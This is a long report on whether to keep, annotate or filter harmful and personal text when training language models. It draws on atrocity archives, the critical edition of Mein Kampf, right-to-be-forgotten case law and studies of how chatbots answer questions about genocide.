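### What carries over to language models

These arguments all concern people and states. They apply to language models only by analogy, and parts of that analogy may fail even if others hold.

The benefit to victims depends on who is listening. In Sierra Leone, the listeners were neighbours, including some who had done the harm. If a developer trains a model on the caption of the Duluth postcard together with a condemnation, the descendants of the murdered men don't hear of it, and nobody responsible has admitted anything. A company can acknowledge its own wrongs, but it has no authority to acknowledge those of a city or a state.

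Public recognition becomes relevant once people talk to the model. A chatbot that tells thousands of users that the lynching never happened would spread a denial, whatever its developer intended. Public recognition is therefore a strong reason to want accurate answers, but a weaker reason to keep the history in the weights, because a model with a search tool can look it up. However, a model without that history in its weights might not run a search when a user mentions in passing that the story is a myth.

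Conditional amnesty has no real counterpart in AI training. South Africa offered it because perpetrators had information that nobody else could supply, whereas a developer already has the harmful text. But applicants for amnesty had to disclose their crimes, not regret them. Rieff mentions Jacques Hechter, a former police captain who admitted to 26 murders and said, "I did a good job, and I'd do it again." Similarly, a model can describe an atrocity accurately, and even condemn it, without becoming less likely to write abuse.

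Learning from a condemned example carries over best to AI models because it doesn't require a victim or a perpetrator to be present. Someone who reads a commission's report decades later can still learn how ordinary officials became torturers and why that was wrong. Maini and colleagues hope their rewritten web pages will teach models in a similar way. But the research on commissions supports this benefit least. Whigham and colleagues found no link between issuing a final report, the part of a commission most like training data, and fewer mass killings.

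A defender of retention could reply that few citizens read truth commission reports, while a model trains on every word. That is a fair reason not to use the country comparisons as evidence for or against retention. The question then depends on training experiments, whose results so far are mixed.

Rieff's case for forgetting also applies differently to a model. A model has no relatives to avenge, so the danger lies in what its users do with its answers. In a town where two communities recently fought, a chatbot that gave each side a flattering version of the war could do the damage Rieff fears. Removing the war from the training data would be a poor remedy, because the residents would still remember it and the model might produce a false account. Training the model to give both sides the same careful account would be a more direct remedy.

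The forgetting Rieff defends is also provisional. He hopes that the need to remember will eventually outweigh the reasons for silence, as it did in Spain, where the graves and many of the files still existed. Spain was thus more like a model that declines to discuss a subject than one that never learned about it. A developer who filters out text about an atrocity can restore it in a later model, but only if the developer kept a copy.

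The rights De Baets describes belong to people, and a developer who filters a dataset doesn't stop anyone from remembering. The exception for schools may matter more. If children learn history from a chatbot, the developer's choice of training data starts to resemble a curriculum, and leaving out the Holocaust or the Duluth lynching becomes much harder to defend.

De Baets's right to stay silent raises a different problem. A survivor who agreed to testify at a public hearing may not want a chatbot to retell the story to strangers. The results from Sierra Leone are a reason to take this seriously, even though reading a chatbot's answer is much milder than facing an attacker at a bonfire. A model could retain the facts of what happened and still leave out graphic details unless a user asks for them.

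Of the four examples, the argument for acknowledgement clearly applies only to the lynching caption, because it records a wrong that people might deny. The forum post may be worth keeping to teach a model what abuse looks like, but it is hardly testimony. The virus paper records no wrong. In the debt notice case, the person with the strongest claim to consideration wants less public attention.

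## Archives of atrocity and annotated editions

Archivists look after the files that truth commissions leave behind when they report and close, along with secret police records, propaganda and photographs of killings. They have to do this without further harming the people who appear in the material. Their work is probably the closest human precedent for keeping harmful text with context.

### Why people keep records of atrocity

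*Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005) sets out guidelines, written for the United Nations, on fighting *impunity*, which is when nobody can bring those responsible for serious abuses to account. The guidelines, which don't bind governments, give three reasons for keeping records.

The first reason to keep these records is that they are evidence. A prosecutor may need an order or a prison register decades later, so under the guidelines anyone who removes, destroys, hides or falsifies archives should face penalties. The second is to guard against "revisionist and negationist arguments", meaning attempts to distort the crimes or deny that they happened. Governments should preserve records and spread knowledge of them for this purpose. The third is that victims and their families have a right to know what happened, including the fate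 of the dead and missing. This right never expires and doesn't depend on a trial.

An archive has to serve each of these purposes differently. A court needs the original document, and a family needs to see one particular file, which strangers perhaps shouldn't read. Resisting denial requires telling the public what the records contain.

### Holding, opening and speaking

An archive can hold a record for decades without showing it to anyone, and it can let someone read the record without repeating or endorsing what it says. Archivists can therefore decide separately whether to hold a record, whether to give access to it and whether to speak about it. The *Basic Principles of the Role of Archivists in Support of Human Rights* likewise distinguish between the preservation of archives and people's ability to gain access to them.

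As the East German regime collapsed, officers of the Stasi, its secret police, began destroying their files, and citizens occupied their offices to stop them. The surviving files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves and contain informers' gossip, private letters and transcripts of tapped telephone calls, much of it false or humiliating. After reunification, Germany decided to keep them and to regulate by law who could see which files.

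The law distinguishes people the Stasi spied on, third parties who merely appear in the files, people who benefited from the Stasi, and Stasi employees, according to the FIM Portal (2023), a German government catalogue of public services. A person's category determines how much they may see and what they pay. People the Stasi spied on pay nothing, while former employees and beneficiaries pay €76.69. Close relatives of someone who is dead or missing need a legitimate reason, and according to the portal they get no access if that person would have opposed it.

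The *Stasi Files Act* also forbids disclosures that would harm other people's legitimate interests. Researchers and journalists can apply for access, but the Bundesarchiv's *Access for research and media* explains that they receive documents only under specified legal conditions. In 2002 a federal court stopped the archive from releasing files on Helmut Kohl, the former West German chancellor, without his consent. The archive kept the files, and the ruling restricted only who could read them.

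When the archive does hand over an informer's report, the reader knows who wrote it and for whom, and the archive doesn't claim that the report is true. Orentlicher's guidelines add that people named in state archives should be able to challenge what a document says about them, and that the archive should include the challenge whenever it supplies the document. This is retention with correction in its simplest form, since the archive keeps the original unchanged and attaches the reply.

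### The critical edition of *Mein Kampf*

A much more elaborate correction is the edition of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* that the Institute for Contemporary History, a research institute in Munich, published in January 2016. It has more than 3,500 notes and runs to nearly 2,000 pages in two volumes, whereas the original has fewer than 800 pages. After the Second World War, the state of Bavaria held the copyright to the book and used it to prevent new German editions. The institute prepared its edition for the copyright's expiry at the end of 2015, 70 years after Hitler's death.

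The historians designed the pages to make the notes hard to ignore. Hitler's text is on the right-hand page, and the commentary surrounds it and fills much of the page opposite. The notes correct false claims, including those about Jews, trace ideas to earlier racist writers and explain terms that readers in the 1920s would have understood. They also compare what Hitler wrote with what the Nazi government later did.

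Some opponents thought that no commentary could justify printing the book. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, feared that a new edition would revive interest in Hitler's ideas. Bavaria had promised €500,000 for the project but withdrew its support in 2013 after protests from survivors. Any critical edition also has to reproduce the whole text to refute it, and readers can skip the notes.

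The historians' best answer was that anyone could already find the text online or buy an old copy, usually with no commentary. The choice was therefore between a book with corrections and a book without them. This argument is strong in the case of *Mein Kampf* but weak for material that is hard to find, such as the virus paper.

The institute planned a first printing of 4,000 copies and sold about 85,000 in the first year. Its director, Andreas Wirsching, said that fears of the edition promoting Hitler's ideology had proved unfounded. There is no sign that the edition did promote it, but the institute was judging its own work, and sales figures don't show what readers learned. The buyers were also unusual, since few people pay €59 for a two-volume annotated edition out of casual curiosity. Their example is therefore weak evidence of how the same text would affect someone who came across it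 by accident.

The layout would also be lost in training, because a language model processes text as one long sequence of tokens. Software that converts the page into such a sequence might put a note hundreds of words after the passage it corrects, too late to affect how the model learns to predict Hitler's words. A developer would need to rearrange a critical edition before training on it.

### Photographs and warnings

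The Duluth caption describes a photograph, and people have long argued about whether to show such pictures. Supporters of showing them argue that they are hard to deny and make the crime real to people who would rather not think about it. In 1955, after two white men murdered 14-year-old Emmett Till in Mississippi, his mother, Mamie Till-Mobley, insisted on an open coffin and let the press publish photographs of the body. The pictures helped mobilise the civil rights movement.

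But Till-Mobley chose to show them. The Duluth photograph exists because people wanted a souvenir of the murders, and neither the victims nor their families agreed to it. Makhortykh (2023), in *No AI After Auschwitz?*, counts evidence produced against the victims' will among the main ethical problems in managing information about genocide. Some scholars go further and argue that any depiction of such violence is inadequate, so showing nothing may be more truthful. Hiding the victims' identities can also do harm, because it can erase their voices, as the killers intended.

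Showing the pictures may also have less effect over time. Susan Sontag argued in *On Photography* (1977) that repeated exposure to images of atrocity makes them seem less real, though she came to doubt this in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003). Duluth's memorial, which opened in 2003, offers an alternative to the pictures. It names Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie and shows them as standing figures. A model could likewise name the men and explain what the mob did without describing the victims' bodies.

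Museums and publishers often put a warning in front of disturbing material. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of 12 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (2023). Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but didn't make the material less distressing or affect how much people learned. Most people didn't avoid the material after a warning, and under some conditions a warning made people more likely to look at it.

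These experiments tested only warnings that disturbing material is coming, not notes that explain what is wrong with it, so the results are not evidence against critical editions. They also reveal little about labels in training data, which are meant to change a model's predictions rather than a reader's feelings. They do suggest that a chatbot won't help users much by merely announcing that a subject is sensitive.

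### Footage that platforms deleted

Many Syrians who filmed bombings and executions during the civil war put the videos on YouTube, partly because keeping the only copy on a phone was dangerous. In 2017 YouTube began using a new automated system to find extremist videos, and it removed thousands of videos that documented the war, along with some whole channels. A film of an execution may look the same whether the killers posted it as propaganda or an activist posted it as evidence, so the software had trouble distinguishing the two, just as a text filter can fail to distinguish a threat from testimony.

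Such videos can be important evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people, and relied partly on videos from social media. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the online material cited in its reports and found that about 11% had disappeared. Platforms may keep removed videos for a time, but investigators can't request a video if they don't know it existed. If the person who filmed a video has died or lost the original, removing it can destroy the evidence.

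Volunteers responded by making their own copies. The Syrian Archive, a project of the organisation Mnemonic, saves footage before platforms can remove it. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mnemonic and a UN team investigating crimes in Iraq have used AI to search hundreds of thousands of hours of video. Their software has to recognise an execution, just as YouTube's did, but Mnemonic keeps what its software finds.

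Developers who filter training data could also keep the removed text in restricted storage. The originals usually stay online, but the stored copies would let researchers check the filter for mistakes.

### From finding documents to writing answers

Makhortykh sees archives as the closest human parallel to search engines, since both decide which records people will see. A search engine may rank a denial site above a museum, but each page has its own author and address. Around 2000, searches such as "Did the Holocaust really happen?" tended to return denial sites, because reliable institutions hadn't thought to answer such questions. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum responded by expanding its online resources and working with Google to make them easier to find.

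Generative AI changes the task because, as Makhortykh and colleagues explain, it produces its own account instead of only pointing to sources. In *Dimensions in Testimony*, which several museums use, visitors question a recording of a Holocaust survivor, and software picks the most suitable reply from answers the survivor really gave. The software may pick badly, but it can't invent an answer. A chatbot that plays Anne Frank, by contrast, writes sentences in her voice that she never said. *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) examines the risks and possible benefits of adding such artificial "duplicates" to survivors' testimony.

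*AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* (Shur-Ofry, 2025) draws on the historian Saul Friedlander, who argued that the Holocaust was so extreme that people struggle to grasp it as something that really happened. Letters, photographs and witness statements help to overcome this, but a smooth summary, even an accurate one, keeps readers away from them. Models also tend to repeat the best-known version of the past. When Shur-Ofry's group asked them about prominent historical figures, their answers clustered around a few names, such as Lincoln and Darwin, and were much less varied than people's.

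More training data would only partly solve this. Lee and colleagues note in their white paper on Holocaust memory that major libraries have typically digitised less than 10% of their collections, and archives and museums even less. Most of their holdings therefore can't reach a model.

### What models say about genocide

Ulloa, a computational social scientist, and specialists in four genocides tested whether models repeat deniers' claims (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*). They put each yes-or-no question to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in English and one other language, and required the models to justify their answers. The Holodomor in the table is the famine that Stalin's government caused in Ukraine in 1932–1933.

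| Subject | Other language | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian | 2 of 90 |
| Holocaust | German | 5 of 90 |
| Rwanda | French | 10 of 90 |
| Cambodia | Khmer | 20 of 100 |

Not every wrong answer was denial. When asked in German whether "genocide" was the right word for the killing of Jews in Europe in 1930–1950, Llama answered no on the grounds that the dates should have been 1933–1945. Most of the errors on Rwanda came from one trick question about whether a tribunal had convicted an army officer of *conspiracy* to commit genocide. It had convicted him of genocide, but not of conspiracy.

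The errors on Cambodia are more worrying. The models got 18 of 55 answers wrong in Khmer but only 2 of 45 in English. In one Khmer answer, Llama blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide and used a derogatory word for them. Other answers described the Khmer Rouge, who carried out the killings, as patriots who had made minor mistakes. Mixtral could barely answer in Khmer, which accounts for part of the gap. The printed answer key also wrongly gives "no" as the answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, even though the paper notes that a tribunal found that they had. If the researchers scored the answers with that key, they counted some correct ones as wrong.

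A shortage of text is a likely cause, since only about 0.12% of web content is in Khmer. It can't be the whole explanation, because Ukrainian makes up only 0.44% and the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. Still, a developer who filters out violent text could make the problem worse in languages that already have little text.

#### Leaving out the worst

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of subjects in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* They collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions and wrote an accurate and a distorted account of each. They asked five medium-sized models to write about the events in 11 formats, such as a textbook chapter or a museum label. Three other models judged which account each answer was closer to.

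With neutral prompts, between 10.6% and 31.6% of the answers failed to match the accurate account, depending on the model. Very few of these failures presented the distorted version as true. In the worst model, such answers made up 4.2% of the failures, or about 1.3% of all answers. More often the models left out or softened the worst facts. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would be one example. Social media posts and museum labels were among the least accurate formats, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate.

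When the prompt asked for the distorted version, between 80.7% and 96.9% of the answers failed. This partly measures whether models follow instructions, since a model may write one side of a debate on request and still give the facts correctly when asked for them. A history teacher might have good reasons to make such a request, but a denier could publish the same text without mentioning the prompt. The study also involved no professional historians, and the researchers chose the events themselves.

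#### Moral comments without a historian

*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) examines the facts and moral comments in 666 answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, collected in September 2023 from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. At best about half were accurate, and Bard sometimes invented witnesses and quoted their testimony. These systems are long out of date, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

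The chatbots often added moral comments, calling events "dark chapters" or urging readers to remember them, but they did so very unevenly. Bard moralised in more than 80% of its answers when asked in English about particular massacres of Poles, but only a quarter as often when asked in Russian. Bing Chat moralised in over 60% of its Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. A reader who compared the answers might conclude that some victims mattered more than others.

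Lee and colleagues' white paper describes similar habits in newer models, including tidy moral lessons and a tendency to end on resilience and hope. Such comments resemble the notes in a critical edition, but a historian's note addresses one claim and can be checked. A phrase like "humanity's darkest chapter" would fit almost any massacre and doesn't correct any errors in the text.

Newer tests are more encouraging, though they concern propaganda in general. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* describes research by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, in which every leading chatbot tested rejected antisemitism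 less effectively in Persian than in English.

### A store that is also a speaker

The comparison between archives and models fails because a model can't separate holding a record from giving access to it and speaking about it. An archive can leave a propaganda leaflet in a box, but training a model on the leaflet changes the weights that produce every answer, including answers to people who have never heard of the leaflet.

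Unlike a model's developer, an archivist can also control access to individual records, giving a historian the whole leaflet and a journalist a copy with names blacked out, while the original stays intact. A developer can check who its users are and refuse certain requests, but these controls govern the use of the whole model. They also fail when a jailbreak works, and they disappear if the developer publishes the weights. This difference is decisive for the virus paper, because a library could reserve it for approved researchers, while anyone could get the technique from a published model that has learned it.

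Finally, the leaflet in the archive preserves its author's own words. In a model's answer, the propaganda, the historian's criticism and the model's own wording all come from the same process of predicting the next token. Quotation marks don't guarantee that a quotation is real, as Bard's invented witnesses showed. Readers who doubt a model's account have to find the original elsewhere, whereas the Munich edition prints Hitler's text beside the notes.

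Archives aren't neutral either. Makhortykh describes how governments have released records that suit them and suppressed others, and a catalogue entry can mislead as badly as a chatbot. But when an archive describes a record wrongly, a later historian can check the original and correct the description, whereas nobody can find the original by inspecting a model's weights.

The case for archives therefore mostly supports keeping the original documents. A court can't convict anyone on a model's paraphrase, and a family looking for a missing relative needs the actual file, so neither loses anything when a developer filters text about an atrocity out of a training set. Resisting denial is the exception, because it depends on what people hear about the past, and more and more people ask chatbots. Shur-Ofry and a co-author have proposed that companies whose AI tells people about the past should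 owe them a legal duty of integrity, which would include aiming for consistency with historical facts. A developer would find that duty hard to meet with a model that had never learned of the Duluth lynching, unless the model could look it up in a separate document store.

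## The right to be forgotten

An archive keeps records because the public may need them, but people named in those records sometimes have good reason to want them forgotten. European courts have dealt with this conflict for more than a decade. Their best-known case concerns a notice much like the debt notice among the four examples.

### An auction notice from 1998

In January and March 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed announcements of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. It later put its old issues online. By 2010 the proceedings had been over for years, but anyone who typed his name into Google still got links to the two pages. He asked Spain's data protection authority to make the newspaper remove or alter the pages and to make Google stop linking to them.

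The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper. A government ministry had ordered the announcements published to attract as many bidders as possible, so the newspaper had a legal justification. The authority upheld the complaint against Google, and Google challenged that decision in court.

The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled against Google in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). The judges reasoned that a search engine gives anyone who types a name an organised overview of that person, drawn from pages that would otherwise be hard to connect, so it can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. They also held that a company may lose the right to process accurate, lawfully published information once it is no longer relevant. The announcements in this case had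 been published 16 years earlier to help sell a property.

People can therefore ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, without showing that the links harm them. Their privacy normally outweighs both the search engine's profits and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for their name, though it may not if the person plays a role in public life. The page itself stays online, and a search for property auctions in 1998 can still lead to it. Costeja González won his case, but the judgment names him and describes the debt.

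### Article 17 and its exceptions

The CJEU was interpreting a 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018. Article 17 of the GDPR contains the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. A company must erase personal data if, for example, it no longer needs them for their original purpose, it used them unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent. It must also erase them if the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue using them.

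The right doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty, public health or a legal claim. Scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest are also exempt if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

A newspaper can usually rely on the exception for freedom of expression. A university that trained a model on old newspapers to study household debt might rely on the research exception. The maker of a general chatbot would find it harder to rely on either, because its product is neither journalism nor an archive. It could still argue that its users have an interest in receiving information.

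### A doctor's name in a news archive

In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* reported on several fatal road accidents. It gave the full name of a doctor, known in the court records as G., who had caused one of the accidents after drinking, killing two people. G. received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006, which erased the conviction from the criminal record.

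Two years later, *Le Soir* put its archive online for free. G. said the article became the first Google result for his name. He feared losing patients and asked the newspaper to remove the article, or at least his name. The newspaper refused, and Belgian courts ordered it to replace his name with the letter X. The newspaper's publisher, Patrick Hurbain, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights.

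In the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the judges rejected the complaint by 12 votes to 5. They held that press archives should normally stay complete and authentic, so a person who wants an article altered must show serious harm. This is a stricter condition than the one in Google Spain. The judges then set out seven criteria:

| Criterion | G.'s case |
|---|---|
| Nature of the information | A fatal accident that led to a conviction but attracted little publicity |
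| Time since the events and publication | 16 years between the article and the first request |
| Present interest | Little beyond road safety statistics |
| The person's fame and later conduct | Unknown to the public and avoided the media |
| Harm from keeping the article online | Patients and colleagues could easily learn of the conviction |
| Ease of access | Free to everyone |
| Effect on press freedom | Only the name changed, and the printed edition stayed intact |

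The Belgian appeal court had also considered adding a note to the article. It rejected the idea because the note would have let the stigma continue indefinitely.

Judge Carlo Ranzoni and four colleagues dissented. In their view, people who want to be forgotten should turn to search engines first, and courts should order changes to an archive only as a last resort. They saw no evidence of serious harm. They also warned that publishers who fear such orders may leave names out of new articles or put fewer reports online.

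The dissenters' best point is that the majority relied partly on the printed edition, which many newspapers no longer have. Even in this case, the publisher's lawyer told the court that the name had also disappeared from the newspaper's internal master copy, although the Belgian appeal court had not considered that necessary. On the other hand, delisting was hardly a realistic alternative at the time. The newspaper had written to Google three times in 2010 and 2011 and, by its own account, received no answer.

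### Four remedies for a model

The two cases involve four remedies, and each has a rough equivalent for a language model:

| Remedy | For a newspaper page | For a model | Main weakness for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the page | Filter the text out before training, or retrain without it | Copies on other sites teach the same fact |
| Delisting | Keep the page but drop it from searches for the name | Block answers that connect the name with the debt | The fact stays in the weights |
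| Anonymisation | Replace the name | Replace the name in the training text | Other details may identify the person |
| Rectification | Correct the page or add a note | Correct the answer through training or a search tool | The answer may still mention the debt |

Blocking an answer is harder than delisting a page. A search engine can drop a link from a list of results, but a chatbot can express the same fact in many ways. Its filter would have to catch even a remark that someone "had money trouble in the nineties". If the filter blocked the name instead, users would get no answers about other people who share it.

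Removing the name works well for the debt notice, and Judge Frédéric Krenc's opinion in Hurbain supports this remedy. Krenc, who voted with the majority, found it hard to see how, twenty years later, G.'s identity mattered to an article about road accidents.

Correcting an answer has proved difficult in practice, though it should be the easiest remedy. In 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

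### The law on models in late 2026

Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for everyone in its training data. Authorities have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use, including both attacks on the model and ordinary questions. A chatbot that describes the auction when a user enters the debtor's name would fail this test. Few large models are likely to pass, because they memorise parts of their training text.

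If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the training dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. Any order must be proportionate, so a company is unlikely to have to erase a model because of a single item, such as a debt notice.

The opinion also lists measures that companies can take to protect people:

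- They can wait between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object.
- They can let people report memorised data, then reproduce the answer and try to unlearn it.
- They can filter the model's output.
- They can replace real names in the training text with fake ones. A fake name may belong to a real person, though, who would then seem to have had the debt, so a neutral placeholder like the Belgian court's X is safer.

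But the opinion doesn't settle whether blocking an answer satisfies Article 17 if the fact stays in the weights.

#### False statements about named people

In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was (noyb, 2025). ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Dawn reports that noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model.

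Deleting training data might not have helped Holmen. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, ChatGPT may have invented the story because it lacked information about him, and the false answers stopped once it began searching the web for people's names. Filtering out everything about a person could therefore keep a model from repeating true information about their past but lead it to make up false claims about them.

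#### Rulings and proposed changes

Enforcement has achieved little so far. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period. When the paper was written, the court had not yet published its reasons and an appeal was still possible.

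Informal pressure has worked better. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training. But an opt-out helps only with future models. The Italian fine did not concern an individual's erasure request, so it offered little guidance on what Article 17 requires for an existing model.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that end up in a model despite efforts to avoid them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data out of the model's answers. Ordinary debts are not sensitive data, but the proposal would write into law the idea that suppression can sometimes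 replace deletion. The package was still controversial in September 2026, when Antipov (2026), in *Поздравляем, мы теперь биоматериал для ChatGPT*, accused the authorities of giving up citizens' rights to please technology companies.

### Why forget something true?

Neither Costeja González nor G. claimed that the newspaper had its facts wrong. Kolpakov argues in *The AI right to unlearn* that the deeper purpose of Article 17 is self-determination, meaning a person's authority to decide when the past stops defining the present.

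The argument starts from the idea that people change and that others should judge them mainly by what they are like now. A search engine or chatbot makes this difficult by giving everyone who asks the same old fact, often with nothing about the years since, so a true fact may leave a false impression. If the public has little use for the link between the fact and the person's name, removing it does others little harm and may give the person a fair chance at a job or a flat.

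The law already limits how long businesses can hold some debts against people, even though a landlord, for example, may want to know about an old debt. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep records of people's release from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. A chatbot that retained information about an auction from 1998 would undermine such limits.

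The argument is weaker for people who enter public life. If a former debtor becomes finance minister, voters have a reasonable interest in how that person once handled money. Ranzoni used this possibility to defend archives, but it also favours remedies that are easy to reverse. A developer can lift a block on an answer in a day, whereas restoring filtered text to a model takes further training.

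### Content that names nobody

The virus paper contains no information about the people it endangers, so none of them could use Article 17 to have it erased. A moral argument can go further than the law, but most of the reasons for forgetting a debt don't apply to the paper. A debt becomes less relevant over time, whereas a technique for spreading a virus may be just as dangerous in 16 years. The virus's potential victims also need safety from an attack rather than the privacy the debtor asks for.

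The paper also needs a stronger remedy, because a single determined attacker could cause a disaster with the virus technique, whereas a block that stops nearly every casual user would solve most of the debtor's problem. The case for filtering the paper must therefore be based on how large the danger is and whether filtering would reduce it.

The forum post is a little closer to the debt notice because it affects how others see members of a minority. But their objection is that the post is a lie, whereas the debt notice was true but outdated. Some may want the public to know that people write such things, which is a reason to keep a record of the abuse.

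The interest in being forgotten hardly supports removing the lynching caption. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, and in Hurbain the judges distinguished G.'s accident from offences so serious that time doesn't reduce their significance. A descendant of someone in the mob might want to keep the family name out of a chatbot's answers, but a developer could omit the name without removing information about the murders.

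Under Hurbain, courts must choose the measure that suits the aim and restricts the press least. This principle does apply to all four examples, so a developer could ask whether removing a name or a paragraph would be enough before discarding a whole document.

### The fear of losing collective memory

Sixteen organisations and academic groups, including the publisher of *The Guardian*, intervened in Hurbain to defend archives. They argued that journalists can't investigate what they can't find, and that an ordinary report may later become important to historians. Media Defence, one of the sixteen, says that anonymisation, unlike delisting, fundamentally changes the archive and affects the historical record.

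This objection is weaker against developers, who leave the archives intact. But a delisted page can still appear in other searches, while a model that never learned a fact can't use it to answer any question. The organisations also feared that publishers would delete articles to avoid lawsuits. A developer that received thousands of requests would have the same incentive to remove whatever anyone complained about.

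OpenGlobalRights' *Remember me not* argues that having algorithms forget people protects their freedom to move beyond past harms, and doesn't mean erasing history. This is convincing for a private citizen's past debts but not for a politician's past, which is part of a country's history.

*Collective memory or the right to be forgotten* (Stainforth, 2021) shows that the EU has promoted both remembering and forgetting. In 2005 the European commissioner Viviane Reding called for putting Europe's libraries online because "without a collective memory, we are nothing". Five years later she introduced the right to be forgotten. The two policies don't contradict each other, because the first concerns cultural collections and the second personal data. Stainforth mainly criticizes the EU for treating memory as a storehouse, although remembering always involves selecting some things and forgetting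 others.

*Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to machine learning. It distinguishes unlearning from *erasure*, which removes stored data or disables access to them, and from *exclusion*, which keeps people or events out of a dataset from the start. It uses *forgetting* for all the social and technical processes that make something unavailable. By this definition, using a word list to filter out pages in a minority dialect makes a model forget, although nobody asked for it and the people affected may never find out.

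In *Memory Undone*, Makovska and colleagues argue that forgetting can protect people or silence them, so developers should make it intentional, transparent and accountable. The paper is a short proposal for a talk and doesn't describe how developers would do this. Transparency is also difficult when the aim is privacy, because a public list of people whose debts a model has forgotten would remind people of those debts. A developer could instead publish how many requests it granted and refused, with the reasons, and show the names only to an outside auditor. Word lists and toxicity filters rarely raise this privacy problem, so developers could publish the filtering rules and a sample of the removed text.

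## Recognition without reproduction

An archive can hold a propaganda leaflet without showing it to anyone or imitating it. Developers don't have that option with ordinary pretraining, because a model learns about a text by learning to write it. Some newer designs change the training loss to try to separate the two. Others put the harmful material where most users can't reach it.

### Reading harmful words without learning to write them

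Every token in a training text has two roles. The model has to predict it, and then uses it as context for predicting the tokens that follow. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, keep only the role as context for harmful tokens. A classifier first marks tokens as high-risk or low-risk. The loss on a document is then

loss = −[sum of log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) over low-risk tokens] − [sum of f(xᵢ) over high-risk tokens]

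In the *masked* version, f is 0, so the model is not trained to produce the harmful words. In the *unlikelihood* version, f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)), which penalises the model for assigning high probability to a harmful word. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01.

Suppose someone answers the forum post by writing, "These people are our neighbours, and you are calling for violence against them." The developer trains the model to predict this reply, but not the word "vermin" in the original post. Predicting the reply is easier if the model represents what the post meant. An abusive post that nobody answered would teach it much less.

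#### The toxicity test

Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model. They replaced about 5% of these tokens with Reddit documents that OLMo's developers had excluded with a toxicity filter. A classifier rated 34 million of the Reddit tokens as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The masked version computed no loss on either group. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model.

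Ordinary training on the Reddit documents made the model better at recognising toxicity, but it also wrote more of it. Both selective-loss models recognised toxicity even better and wrote less of it. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences recognised toxicity no better than the original OLMo, so the improvement came from the abusive content and not from Reddit's style or subjects. The 4chan experiment had no such control.

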